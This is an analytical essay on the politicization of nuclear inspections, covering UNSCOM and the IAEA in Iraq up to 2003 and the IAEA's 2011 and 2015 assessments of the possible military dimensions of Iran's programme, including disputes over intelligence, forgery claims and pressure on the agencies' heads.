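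Missing documents were ambiguous, because a government that had burned its files or never kept good ones would have as little to hand over as one that was hiding them. UNSCOM had the same trouble with missiles. Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, chaired a panel that reviewed Iraq's disarmament in early 1999, and 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. His *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 operational missiles that Iraq had imported in the prohibited range. But nobody had recovered any remnants of 50 conventional warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed without inspectors present. For missile engines, UNSCOM had to compare the estimated weight of the components with the weight of the ingots and scrap that Iraq showed it. Iraq also said it had lost 550 shells filled with mustard gas.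 Any of these gaps could have been bad bookkeeping or a small hidden stock.

In January 2003 inspectors found about 2,000 pages, mostly on laser physics and laser enrichment, in the home of a former nuclear scientist. The IAEA learned nothing important from them. Someone who distrusted Iraq could take the papers as proof that it was hiding records in private houses, but a scientist might also have kept his old work. ElBaradei cited them as an example of what Iraq should have volunteered.

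It was fair to put the burden of proof on Iraq, which knew what it had done and had lied about it. But the Council never settled how much proof would be enough. Amorim's panel repeated a warning that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove the absence of "readily concealable objects or activities" across a whole country, and that how much to accept "is a policy judgement". In its work programme of March 2003, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament* (2003), the IAEA said it could not guarantee the absence of "simulations on personal computers or laboratory work by a few scientists". Iraq therefore could not have satisfied a government that demanded certainty, however fully it cooperated.

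The rules for lifting sanctions made the missing standard matter more. Under resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all required disarmament steps, so any permanent member could prolong the ban by withholding agreement. By early 1999, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States and Britain insisted on full disarmament first, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring to prevent rearmament. Governments were reading the same inspection reports but choosing different levels of acceptable risk. These were political decisions on findings, the third of the four senses of politicization.

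### More months or a further breach

On 27 January 2003 ElBaradei told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace". According to the IAEA's text of the speech, he also criticised Iraq, which had opened every site but was waiting for requests when it should have been offering documents and witnesses. The first three people the IAEA asked to interview in private had refused. By mid-March the IAEA had interviewed 17 people at places it chose, but only two of them both privately and without a tape recorder.

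Iraq's cooperation improved. On 7 March ElBaradei said Iraq had been forthcoming for the past three weeks, "possibly as a result of ever-increasing pressure", and he expected to give the Council a thorough assessment "in the very near future". The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the official British investigation of the war, quotes both remarks.

The American and British governments thought Iraq had already missed its final opportunity. Their draft of a further resolution, which CBS News published, invoked the clauses of resolution 1441 on false statements, omissions and full cooperation. On this reading, Iraq was in breach even if the inspectors found no weapon, and giving them more time would not change that. The text of resolution 1441 gave the argument some support, because the Council had demanded that Iraq cooperate "immediately, unconditionally,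 and actively", and by ElBaradei's account Iraq had not.

The argument was weaker on the nuclear issue, because the IAEA had not found Iraq's nuclear declaration to be false. The declaration matched what the agency already knew about the years before 1998, and the agency was still checking the later period. If paragraph 4 required both a defective declaration and a failure to cooperate, as its "and" suggests, the nuclear evidence had established only the failure to cooperate. The paragraph also left the assessment to the Council.

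Cooperation on access was easier to judge than purpose, because inspectors could see whether guards opened a gate or kept it shut. But nobody could say whether Iraq was cooperating fully without knowing what it was still holding back, which was the point in dispute. On 27 January Blix told the Council that Iraq appeared not to have come to a "genuine acceptance" of disarmament. This was a judgment about a government's state of mind, and Powell quoted it in his speech to the Council nine days later.

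The case for more time also rested on how verification works. UNMOVIC said that if Iraq handed over prohibited missiles, inspectors could confirm their destruction within days or weeks. They might need documents, laboratory samples and interviews to confirm that something did not exist. UNMOVIC expected its whole programme to take months, even with active Iraqi help. Inspectors would therefore need longer to verify Iraq's disarmament if it had already disarmed than if it still had weapons and handed them over.

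On 19 March, with war about to begin, the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, called Iraq's cooperation "hesitant and slow" and said the Council agreed on that, but he denied that it was a reason for war. So much of the final dispute was about what the inspectors' findings justified, which was a question for governments.

### Why suspicion was reasonable

Iraq's record gave governments good reason to doubt it, and ElBaradei accepted this. In February 2003, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*, he said that inspectors could assess whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation. But given Iraq's clandestine past, he said, they needed that cooperation to reach the high degree of assurance the Council required.

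Iraq's biological weapons programme gives a sceptic a stronger example than the failure before 1991, which is the one usually cited. After the war, inspectors could look beyond what Iraq declared and go wherever they liked, yet Iraq concealed the full programme from them for four years, until 1995. The crash effort with the reactor fuel also stayed hidden until then.

Biological agents are easier to hide, however. Amorim's panel noted that Iraq could make them with simple equipment, most of it dual-use, while a uranium enrichment plant needs thousands of machines or very large magnets. By March 2003 the IAEA had inspected more than 1,600 buildings at 148 locations, 27 of them new to the agency. It found that Iraq's industry had decayed badly, and that less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked at the company that succeeded their group. Governments had named eight sites where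 they suspected nuclear work, and inspectors found no sign of it at any of them.

Iraq's past deception was a good reason to start with strong suspicion and demand intrusive inspections, but a much weaker reason to remain as suspicious after those inspections had found nothing, particularly at the places the accusers had named.

### Intelligence work inside UNSCOM

UNSCOM depended on governments for experts and intelligence, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used it for spying. The reports concerned two separate operations, and the evidence for them differs.

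The Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio traffic of the security services, which were hiding weapons and protecting Saddam. According to press reports, the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The reports also claimed that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. An administration spokesman told CBS News that nobody had used intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM for "regime-change activities".

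The other operation would have been a more serious abuse. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM reportedly did not know, and the information had nothing to do with its mandate. The report relied on unnamed officials, and the White House and State Department would not comment on it directly. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekéus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing about the operation. Annan's office had said it had "only rumours" about the earlier allegations, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999).

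Washington was an interested party, so the intelligence it supplied to UNSCOM risked being partisan, which is the second sense of politicization. The spying took information out of the inspections and does not fit any of the four senses well, but it gave substance to accusations of bias, the fourth sense. Saddam had long called some inspectors spies, as RFE/RL noted, and governments could no longer dismiss the charge. The spying does not show that UNSCOM reached any wrong conclusion about Iraq's weapons.

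Russia was angry that Butler's criticism of Iraqi cooperation in December 1998 had opened the way to the air strikes, according to Inter Press Service, and it wanted him replaced. France sought an inspection system that did not rely on officials on loan from governments. Amorim's panel recommended that the UN employ its own inspectors wherever possible, and Blix later described UNMOVIC's staff as experts "who owe their allegiance to the United Nations".

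### Pressure on Blix and ElBaradei

Blix had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, so critics could hold its failure before 1991 against him. In April 2002 The Washington Post reported that US deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz had asked the CIA to examine Blix's record there. Blix later wrote that Vice President Dick Cheney had told him and ElBaradei in October 2002 that the United States was ready to discredit inspections in favour of disarmament. If Blix's account is accurate, this was pressure on inspectors, the first sense, and it came before inspections resumed.

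On 16 March 2003 Cheney said on television that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong", and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing. Cheney was alleging incompetence, though this comes closest to an accusation of bias. It was a legitimate kind of argument, since an inspector's record is evidence of how far to trust him. But Cheney was judging the inspections of 2003 largely by those of the 1980s, when inspectors had far weaker powers.

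There is little sign that the pressure changed what the inspectors reported. ElBaradei's finding on the tubes became firmer between January and March, and Blix continued to report findings that were awkward for Iraq as well as for Washington.

The documentary evidence of surveillance concerns diplomats rather than inspectors. In March 2003 The Observer published a leaked memo in which an official of the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, asked for British help in monitoring Security Council delegations before a vote on Iraq. These delegations represented the governments that would decide how to act on the inspectors' findings. Katharine Gun, the British translator who leaked the memo, openly admitted it, and prosecutors dropped the case against her in 2004. Blix said he suspected that he had been bugged too, but he had no proof. In December 2004 The Washington Post,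 citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to remove him. If that is true, it was pressure on the head of an inspection agency, though the dispute had by then moved on to Iran.

### What Saddam Hussein wanted

Duelfer, the former deputy head of UNSCOM, led the Iraq Survey Group when it published its main report in 2004. The group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had declined steadily afterwards. It found no concerted effort to restart the work. But it concluded that Saddam still had nuclear ambitions and wanted to restore his weapons capabilities once sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered.

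The group found no written plan for this revival and no staff assigned to it. Its conclusion may well be right, but it was an inference about what Saddam wanted, based largely on what his lieutenants had understood from long association with him and from his occasional remarks. They gave their accounts as prisoners or under occupation, when they had reasons to blame him or to please their questioners.

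Inspectors probably could not have verified that wish in 2003. There was no building to visit or document to find, and the people who knew Saddam best were unlikely to discuss his ambitions while he was in power. Even a truthful answer would have described what he hoped to do in circumstances that had not yet arisen. Yet the Council had come close to asking for verification of intent. It cited "the need to be assured of Iraq's peaceful intentions" in the preamble to resolution 687, and the IAEA's third open question was whether Iraq had definitively abandoned its programme. The Survey Group's evidence indicates that Iraq had abandoned the work but that Saddam had not given up the idea of resuming it.

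The IAEA had designed its long-term monitoring so that it would not need to know what Saddam intended. According to Amorim's panel, the plan assumed that Iraq could still use any relevant material or technology it obtained for weapons purposes, so inspectors would monitor its machines, imports and rivers regardless. This would have worked only while Iraq admitted the inspectors and the Council kept supporting them, and no such monitoring took place between 1998 and 2002.

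## The 2011 report on possible military dimensions of Iran's programme

The NPT allowed Iran a civilian nuclear programme, so a working centrifuge did not in itself prove a breach, as it would have in Iraq, where the ceasefire banned nuclear work. Hibbs recounts that in February 2003 the IAEA confirmed Iran had secretly developed the means to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. The agency soon found that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for two decades. Iran then applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily until February 2006. Inspectors reconstructed much of the programme's history from samples, interviews and Iran's admissions.

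That investigation was mostly about undeclared nuclear material. From 2005 the IAEA also had to ask whether Iran had tried to design a warhead, and much of its evidence on this came from other governments. It called these questions the "possible military dimensions" of the programme and published its analysis of them in November 2011, as an annex to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (GOV/2011/65).

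### The "alleged studies" and the work plan

The core of the file was a collection of more than a thousand pages, which the IAEA learned of in 2005 and called the "alleged studies documentation". It contained letters, technical reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. The IAEA said only that a member state had supplied it. Common Dreams (2009), an American news site sceptical of the case against Iran, named the United States as the supplier.

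The papers described three projects, mostly from 2002 and 2003. One concerned "green salt", a uranium compound, and would have provided uranium for an undisclosed enrichment plant. Another dealt with high explosives and fast detonators. In the third, Project 111, engineers worked on fitting a new spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. A key question was whether these were parts of one programme. In May 2008 the IAEA had found no sign that Iran had used nuclear material in any of the studies, and it could not yet show Iran a link between the uranium work and the missile work. It later saw documents that connected them.

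In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed a work plan for settling their outstanding questions, and the IAEA (2007) circulated it at Iran's request. They would take up plutonium experiments, centrifuges, uranium contamination and other matters, closing each file before opening the next. But Iran promised only to review the documents on the alleged studies, which it called "politically motivated and baseless", and report its assessment. The IAEA in turn confirmed that there were "no other remaining issues and ambiguities" about Iran's past activities.

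By February 2008 the IAEA had settled the other six issues. In May, Iran delivered a 117-page assessment of the alleged studies. Iran acknowledged some of the names of people, places and organisations, but it concentrated on defects of form and format and dismissed the allegations as forgery and fabrication. Iran had arguably done what it promised. The IAEA wanted a substantive explanation, which the work plan had not clearly required, and it kept receiving new allegations after agreeing that no other issues remained. In 2011 Iran's atomic energy chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, still offered to take questions only once the IAEA declared the work plan complete, which the IAEA refused to do.

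The plan had also promised Iran access to the documents. In a statement published by Iran Watch as *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, Iran complained that American pressure had kept the IAEA from delivering them. ElBaradei partly agreed, saying in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that releasing papers that posed no proliferation risk "would clearly help" the investigation. He also said that Iran had withheld documents, people and the explanations needed to support its statements. Withholding the evidence from Iran gave it a reasonable excuse for not answering in detail, though it did not make the evidence false.

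### The forgery claim

Iran's most specific argument for forgery concerned a letter. The copy the IAEA had received from a government had handwritten notes naming people who appeared elsewhere in the alleged studies. Iran presented the original, which had no notes. According to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), Iran's ambassador said that an IAEA team had compared the two in January 2008 and accepted the original as authentic. The IAEA later confirmed that it had seen the original.

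This is weak evidence for either side. Someone in Iran could have written on a photocopy in the ordinary course of business, leaving the original clean. A foreign intelligence service could equally have obtained a genuine letter and added the incriminating notes. The letter itself had nothing to do with green salt, so its value as evidence depended entirely on the handwriting. Inspectors had nothing here as decisive as the wrong weekday and the out-of-date law they had found in the Niger documents, either of which was enough to discredit a page.

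Iran also argued that the files were electronic and therefore easy to manipulate. The IAEA replied that they were too extensive and complex for forgery to be likely. That is a good argument against the whole collection being invented, but a weaker one against a forger who added a few fakes to real documents.

### The American estimate of 2007

In December 2007 the American intelligence agencies published a summary of a new estimate on Iran. They concluded with "high confidence" that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and with "moderate confidence" that it had not restarted it, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (2007). The text published by the Acronym Institute shows that by "program" they meant weapon design, weaponization and covert uranium work. This definition excluded the declared enrichment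 plant at Natanz, which would be the hardest part of a bomb effort to build.

The agencies claimed to know when a set of activities had ended, but they were much less sure what Iran's leadership meant to do next. In 2005 they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, the Carnegie Endowment noted. In 2007 they wrote that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons".

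Governments opposed to confronting Iran could cite the estimate's finding that the work had stopped. But the estimate also committed the United States to the view that Iran had had a weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denied. That view can't be counted as separate confirmation of the alleged studies, because if the United States supplied those papers, its analysts had presumably relied on them too.

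### ElBaradei's caution and Amano's decision to publish

ElBaradei resisted calls from some of his staff and from Western governments to give the Board a formal report on the file. According to Hibbs, ElBaradei did so because he wanted to avoid escalating the crisis. He had watched governments go to war over Iraq on claims that his inspectors doubted, and he said an American invasion of Iran would be an "act of madness".

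He held back an overall assessment, but not the allegations themselves. The IAEA had been reporting on the alleged studies since 2006, and in February 2008 the Secretariat gave member states a technical briefing on them. In 2009 excerpts leaked from a paper by the Safeguards Department, the part of the Secretariat that runs inspections. Common Dreams used them to argue that the department had only suspicions about recent years, and that its case for a programme in 2002 and 2003 rested mainly on the alleged studies. It also reported that the documents had caused a serious conflict inside the agency.

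Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009 and reversed ElBaradei's policy. In September 2011 Amano told the Board that he hoped to set out the basis for the IAEA's concerns in more detail, so that all member states would be fully informed. Russia warned throughout that year that Iran's leaders would never confess to weapons work, because doing so would badly compromise the regime, and that publishing the allegations would make it impossible for Iran to admit they were true.

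Russia's argument was about diplomacy, and it would have applied even if every allegation had been accurate. Amano could reasonably reply that governments were already acting on the file, that journalists had parts of it, and that states without their own intelligence services could not judge it unless he published an assessment. ElBaradei's caution also had some merit, since Iran could not properly examine the evidence on which it would be publicly accused. But neither man could avoid a political choice, because a Director General influences what governments do whether he publishes an assessment or withholds it to protect negotiations.

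### The twelve areas of concern

The IAEA focused on an implosion design, in which conventional explosives surround a core of highly enriched uranium and squeeze it until it can sustain a chain reaction. The explosives must go off almost simultaneously over the whole surface, or the core will deform instead of compressing. The annex covers twelve areas, most of them steps in building such a device and mounting it on a missile.

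| Area | Main allegation | Main sources given |
|---|---|---|
| Management | The defence ministry ran the work, later under a scheme called the AMAD Plan | Member states; Iran confirmed an earlier research centre |
| Procurement | People linked to the plan sought fast switches, high-speed cameras and neutron sources | The IAEA's own enquiries and reports made to it |
| Nuclear material | Iran planned a secret source of uranium | Alleged studies; member states |
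| Bomb components | Iran prepared to make uranium metal parts | A document Iran admitted receiving; a member state |
| Detonators | Iran developed fast detonators that could fire together | Alleged studies; Iran's own account |
| Explosive initiation | Iran tested a system for setting off a shell of explosive at many points | Mainly one member state; the IAEA also met a foreign expert |
| Hydrodynamic tests | Iran built an explosives chamber and used substitutes for uranium | Member states; satellite images; a publication |
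| Computer modelling | Iran calculated the behaviour and yield of a bomb core | Two member states |
| Neutron initiator | Iran worked on a capsule to start the chain reaction | Member states |
| Test preparation | Iran practised firing detonators at long range, with the test device down a deep shaft | Member states, including a document in Farsi |
| Missile integration | Engineers fitted a spherical payload to the Shahab 3 | Alleged studies |
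| Fuzing | The payload would explode in the air or on impact | Alleged studies; analysis with outside experts |

Iran's objections varied by area. The dispute over detonators was about their purpose, much like the one over Iraq's tubes. Iran admitted developing the detonators, and told the IAEA in 2008 that it had fired two or three of them within about a microsecond of one another. Two Iranian researchers had presented the work at conferences. Iran said the detonators were for civil and conventional military use. The IAEA accepted that such uses exist, "albeit few", but complained that Iran had never explained its own need for them.

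The dispute over the missile was instead about whether the documents were authentic. If they were, there would be little left to argue about purpose. The Secretariat and experts from states that had not supplied the documents compared the drawings with six possible payloads: biological, chemical, high explosive, electromagnetic pulse, satellite and nuclear. They looked at the size of the payload, the use of several detonators, the option of exploding in the air and the lack of any way to release the contents. They concluded that they could rule out any alternative that would also be expected to burst in the air, such as a chemical weapon. Iran agreed in May 2008 that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme, but said the studies had never taken place.

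The two disputes affected each other. Iran's detonators were a dual-use technology that it had discussed at conferences, but they looked much more like parts for a bomb if the missile drawings were genuine rather than forged. Carlson is right that ambiguous activities become clearer in context, but in Iran much of the context came from the contested papers.

### How the Secretariat tested the evidence

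The IAEA could not publish the sources behind the information it was given, and often did not fully know them. It met several times with the country that had supplied the alleged studies documents to ask what forensic work that country had done on them and where the information had come from. The IAEA then compared the documents with material from elsewhere. More than ten member states had provided purchase records, travel details, financial records and descriptions of how to make explosive parts. The IAEA also used satellite images, scientific publications, its own inspection results and what Iran had told it. It interviewed people who had been involved, including a leading member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology.

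In the early 2000s a member state alleged that Iran was testing high explosives at Parchin, a large military complex. Iran let inspectors visit twice in 2005. They picked out areas of interest from satellite images and found nothing relevant, but later learned that those areas had not included the building they now suspected. Member states later told the IAEA that Iran had installed a large cylindrical chamber at Parchin in 2000 for explosive experiments.

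The IAEA had a lead it could follow without going to Parchin. It established that a foreign expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, using three separate routes that included an interview with him. A member state said he had spent much of his career in a nuclear weapons programme. Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* gives his reported name as Vyacheslav Danilenko and describes him as a former Soviet weapons scientist. The IAEA used one of his publications and other independent evidence to confirm when the cylinder was built, its dimensions, and that it could contain an explosion of up to 70 kg of high explosive. Satellite images of Parchin were consistent with this account.

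This corroboration went well beyond taking a government's word, but it did not establish what Iran had done with the cylinder. The expert's stated job was to help Iran make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions, which manufacturers also produce in closed chambers. The IAEA knew the dimensions and the date but had not been inside the building, and the allegation about bomb experiments still came from member states.

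Agreement among sources is a useful test only if the sources are independent. The IAEA said it had "a wide variety of independent sources", but it did not name the states, and allied intelligence services share material. An outside reader could not tell whether ten governments had each discovered something separately or were repeating the same three or four discoveries. The interviews, publications and procurement records that the IAEA obtained itself are therefore stronger evidence than the number of countries.

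The IAEA also counted Iran's behaviour against it. Around the end of 2003, Iran had completely cleared the site of its defence research centre at Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, saying it was returning the land to the city. The IAEA wrote that this clearance, together with Iran's slow and contradictory answers, tended to increase its concerns. This was a sensible reason to trust Iran less, but an empty site, like Iraq's missing records, is poor evidence of what the people who worked there had been doing.

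### What "overall, credible" asserted

After describing these checks, the IAEA found the information "to be, overall, credible". That finding covers the information as a whole, so particular items could still be wrong. Because the IAEA did not grade the items separately, a reader could not tell how confident it was in any single allegation. The IAEA (2015) later repeated the finding in almost the same words.

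From that information the IAEA further concluded that Iran had carried out activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device". It said that these activities had taken place under "a structured programme" before the end of 2003 and that some were specific to nuclear weapons, which is a judgment of purpose. It did not report that Iran had built a bomb or decided to build one, and it had no evidence that anyone had put uranium into a test device. It asked Iran for clarification but made no finding of non-compliance.

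The IAEA was more tentative about later years. It wrote that some activities had continued after 2003 and "may still be ongoing", but acknowledged that it had less information about this period. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011) pointed out that the sourcing was thin, with one member state behind the claim that work on the neutron initiator continued after 2004 and two behind the claim of computer modelling in 2008 and 2009. Member states also described experiments after 2003 with a smaller version of the explosive system, but linked them to non-nuclear uses.

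Readers did not always keep these distinctions. Henderson (2011) called the report a "damning indictment" in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, published the same day, and his headline described work on a bomb as "continuing". Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Global Issues that the report added new details but the overall picture was familiar. Heinonen, who had run the Safeguards Department under ElBaradei, thought the evidence was detailed but also saw gaps in what the IAEA knew.

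The same report also contains an older kind of dispute, over measured quantities. At a laboratory in Tehran, inspectors had measured natural uranium metal and process waste and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared. Inspectors and Iran could work on that discrepancy by measuring again and checking the records. They had no similar procedure for deciding whether "credible" was the right word for a thousand pages of intelligence gathered by others.

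### The leaked cables about Amano

Late in 2010, newspapers reported on American diplomatic cables about Amano that WikiLeaks had obtained. In an October 2009 cable, US diplomats in Vienna wrote that he was "solidly in the US court on every key strategic decision", including the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'*. They had also described him as a Director General "of all states, but in agreement with us", Gulf News reported in *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path*. Amano declined to comment directly on the cable and said that his investigation was factual and objective, according to Fox News' *UN Nuke Chief Attacks Iran's Lack of Cooperation*.

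If the diplomats reported him accurately, Amano told one party to the dispute, before taking office, that he was on its side. That is damaging for the head of an inspection agency, and it gives Iran's accusation of bias more substance than such accusations usually have. It could also help explain why he published a file that ElBaradei had not.

But the cables are American accounts of what Amano said, and diplomats like to report that a new official is friendly. He had won a close and polarised election with Western support. Hibbs notes that right after the election, Amano assured developing countries that he would put their needs first and not focus too heavily on safeguards. He may have been telling each group what it wanted to hear. A cable of July 2009 reflects better on him. In it, he says he saw himself as a neutral party to Iran's safeguards agreement rather than as an intermediary,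 which is a respectable criticism of ElBaradei's diplomacy.

The cables have no bearing on whether the alleged studies were genuine. American diplomats wrote them two years before the annex, and much of the annex's analysis, including the comparison of payloads, dates from ElBaradei's time. Showing that Amano's sympathies altered the findings would require evidence of a draft he changed or an analyst he overruled, and the published passages contain none.

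### Authority to investigate weapons work

Iran said it had no legal duty to answer the allegations, and there was some basis for this. When states negotiated the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, the Secretariat proposed requiring them to declare weaponization activities, but the final text left this requirement out. In February 2006 the Board itself said the access it wanted to people, dual-use equipment and military workshops went beyond the formal requirements of Iran's agreements. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who had led IAEA inspections in Iraq, and Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, were among the best-known critics of the IAEA's case. Joyner argued that a safeguards agreement limits the IAEA's mandate to nuclear material. Russia also questioned whether the IAEA may investigate weaponization.

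In his Belfer Center paper, Carlson answers that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without nuclear material, so work on the other parts may indicate that a state intends to divert some or already has an undeclared supply. The IAEA is supposed to give timely warning of diversion, and it could hardly do so if it had to ignore a warhead design until uranium went missing. A former Western diplomat quoted by Hibbs called the subject "a grey area" but compared it to tritium, a gas used in some nuclear weapons. States also declined to include tritium reporting in the Additional Protocol, and he thought it absurd to infer that the IAEA could not follow up an allegation of tritium production.

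Carlson seems right that the IAEA may ask. The critics have a stronger case against a duty to open any laboratory on request, because governments had the chance to create that duty and did not. The Security Council largely imposed it on Iran, however. From July 2006 it required Iran to provide the access the Board wanted, and in 2010 it reaffirmed that Iran had to cooperate fully on possible military dimensions, including access to sites, equipment, people and documents. Iran could dispute whether those resolutions were just, but they did not depend on how one interprets the word "safeguards". The legal question would matter more for a state the Council had not singled out.

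Even with the authority, the IAEA might find little. Carlson concedes that in most cases the agency could not specifically assure anyone that a state was doing no weaponization work, because some of that work is so hard to detect.

### Intelligence and the state-level approach

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, makes a different objection. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), he says safeguards became politicized as the agency came to rely on intelligence from certain states, which often insisted on staying anonymous and on keeping the information from the accused. He says the IAEA by definition cannot independently verify intelligence, and that it can use intelligence to ask questions but needs other evidence before going further.

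Rauf's rule is sound, although he overstates the difficulty. Inspectors usually cannot check how a spy obtained a report, but they can sometimes check what the report claims, as they did with the foreign expert's years in Iran. Carlson adds that the IAEA's Statute invites members to pass on helpful information, and that intelligence played an important part in exposing every case of non-compliance up to 2018. The IAEA had not found Natanz by itself. The agency therefore cannot avoid the risk of partisan information, the second sense of politicization, by refusing what members offer. It can reduce the risk by saying which claims it has confirmed and which it is only repeating. It did this in parts of the annex, with phrases such as "has been able to confirm", but its overall verdict covered both kinds of claim.

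The quarrel over intelligence was part of a wider dispute about the state-level approach, the IAEA's practice of designing inspections around a country as a whole. When setting inspection priorities, analysts also consider how well the country has cooperated. In 2012 Russia and others demanded an explanation. They objected that the judgments would be subjective, and asked whether the IAEA had the legal mandate for the approach and whether it would treat states equally.

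Carlson argues that information only helps inspectors decide where to look, and that a finding on compliance still depends on verifying whether a state has diverted nuclear material, or on its failure to cooperate. The 2011 report partly supports him, because its formal conclusion would have stood without the annex. The IAEA concluded that it could not give credible assurance about undeclared material in Iran because Iran was not cooperating, notably by not applying the Additional Protocol. But the annex got the attention, and it was an assessment based largely on information about places that inspectors had not visited or had seen too late.

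The charge of subjectivity is also partly justified. Two analysts can agree on how many centrifuges a country has and still disagree about whether its record of cooperation is good. Treating all countries identically would avoid that judgment, but inspectors would then spend time on states with no realistic route to a weapon. The Secretariat made matters worse by developing the approach largely on its own. It had needed governments' consent for the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, but held that it needed no new authority for this approach. By 2012 several states felt it was unwilling to tell them how it planned to proceed.

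Funding added to the suspicion. Rauf says that American weapons laboratories funded related initiatives and that the United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. The growing work on Iran depended on voluntary contributions from member states, according to Hibbs, and by 2012 verification in Iran cost more than 12 million euros a year, more than in any other country except Japan.

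But Iran was an unusual application of the state-level approach. For other countries, working-level staff write an internal evaluation and update it every year. With Iran, the Director General and the head of safeguards managed the investigation themselves and reported regularly to the Board, which had asked for it. Hibbs writes that most governments came to accept that state-level inspections would not expose them to such an open-ended inquiry.

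## The 2015 final assessment of Iran, area by area

After the 2011 report, the IAEA spent two years trying to agree with Iran on how to investigate the issues the report raised. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no agreement. Under a framework signed in November 2013, Iran carried out fifteen practical steps on its declared programme. But by July 2015 it had finished only one of the three steps that concerned possible military dimensions.

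The inquiry then ended within five months. On 2 December 2015 Amano issued the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (GOV/2015/68), which covers the twelve areas of concern from 2011. Its conclusions are much firmer in some areas than in others.

### The road-map and its deadline

The nuclear deal sped up work on the old questions. On 14 July 2015 Iran, six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran would limit its nuclear programme, and the others would lift sanctions. The same day, Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, signed a "road-map" for answering the old questions. Iran would explain itself in writing by 15 August, and the IAEA would reply with questions by 15 September.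 Experts would then meet in Tehran. All this work had to end by 15 October, and Amano had to deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

Paragraph 14 of E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) repeated the last two dates. It also committed the six powers, all members of the Board, to propose a resolution "with a view to closing the issue". Before inspectors had seen Iran's answers, the powers had therefore chosen to work toward closing it, although the text left the Board free to decide otherwise.

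Iran had to answer the IAEA's questions on time, but it gained nothing more by answering them well, because the deal did not require Iran to satisfy the IAEA or the IAEA to clear Iran. The Wisconsin Project suggests that this may explain why Iran's cooperation was so limited.

### Exploding-bridgewire detonators

In an exploding-bridgewire detonator, a high-voltage surge vaporises a thin wire, and the shock sets off the explosive. The detonator is safer to handle than an ordinary one because it contains no sensitive primary explosive. It also fires with very precise timing, which an implosion bomb needs. The IAEA had information that in 2002 and 2003 Iran had developed such detonators, along with a firing system that could fire several less than a microsecond apart.

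Iran explained its detonator programme mainly as a safety measure. It said its defence ministry had decided in December 2000 to make some work with conventional explosives less dangerous, and in May 2014 it gave inspectors a list of five accidents. The inspectors found that these did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the programme. In October 2015 Iran reported six more accidents, which fell in the right period, but at least one did not seem to involve a detonator.

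Iran also said that around 2007 its oil and gas industry had needed the detonators for cutting devices used deep in boreholes. It showed the IAEA results from a small number of tests. Iran said it suspended this work in 2008 because of the IAEA's interest and resumed it in 2013 with single detonators. The IAEA accepted that this use was "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices".

But a need that arose in 2007 cannot explain work done in 2002 and 2003, so for the earlier period Iran relied on the safety explanation. Inspectors could check that explanation against dates and events, and it fit them poorly. This is some evidence against Iran, though officials who have to justify a fourteen-year-old decision may cite whatever accidents they can find in the files, even if the decision was innocent.

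The IAEA concluded that the detonators "have characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", but acknowledged "a growing use" of them for civilian and conventional military purposes. The first statement describes the hardware and would be true of any fast, precise detonator, whoever made it. The IAEA did not conclude that Iran had developed them for a bomb.

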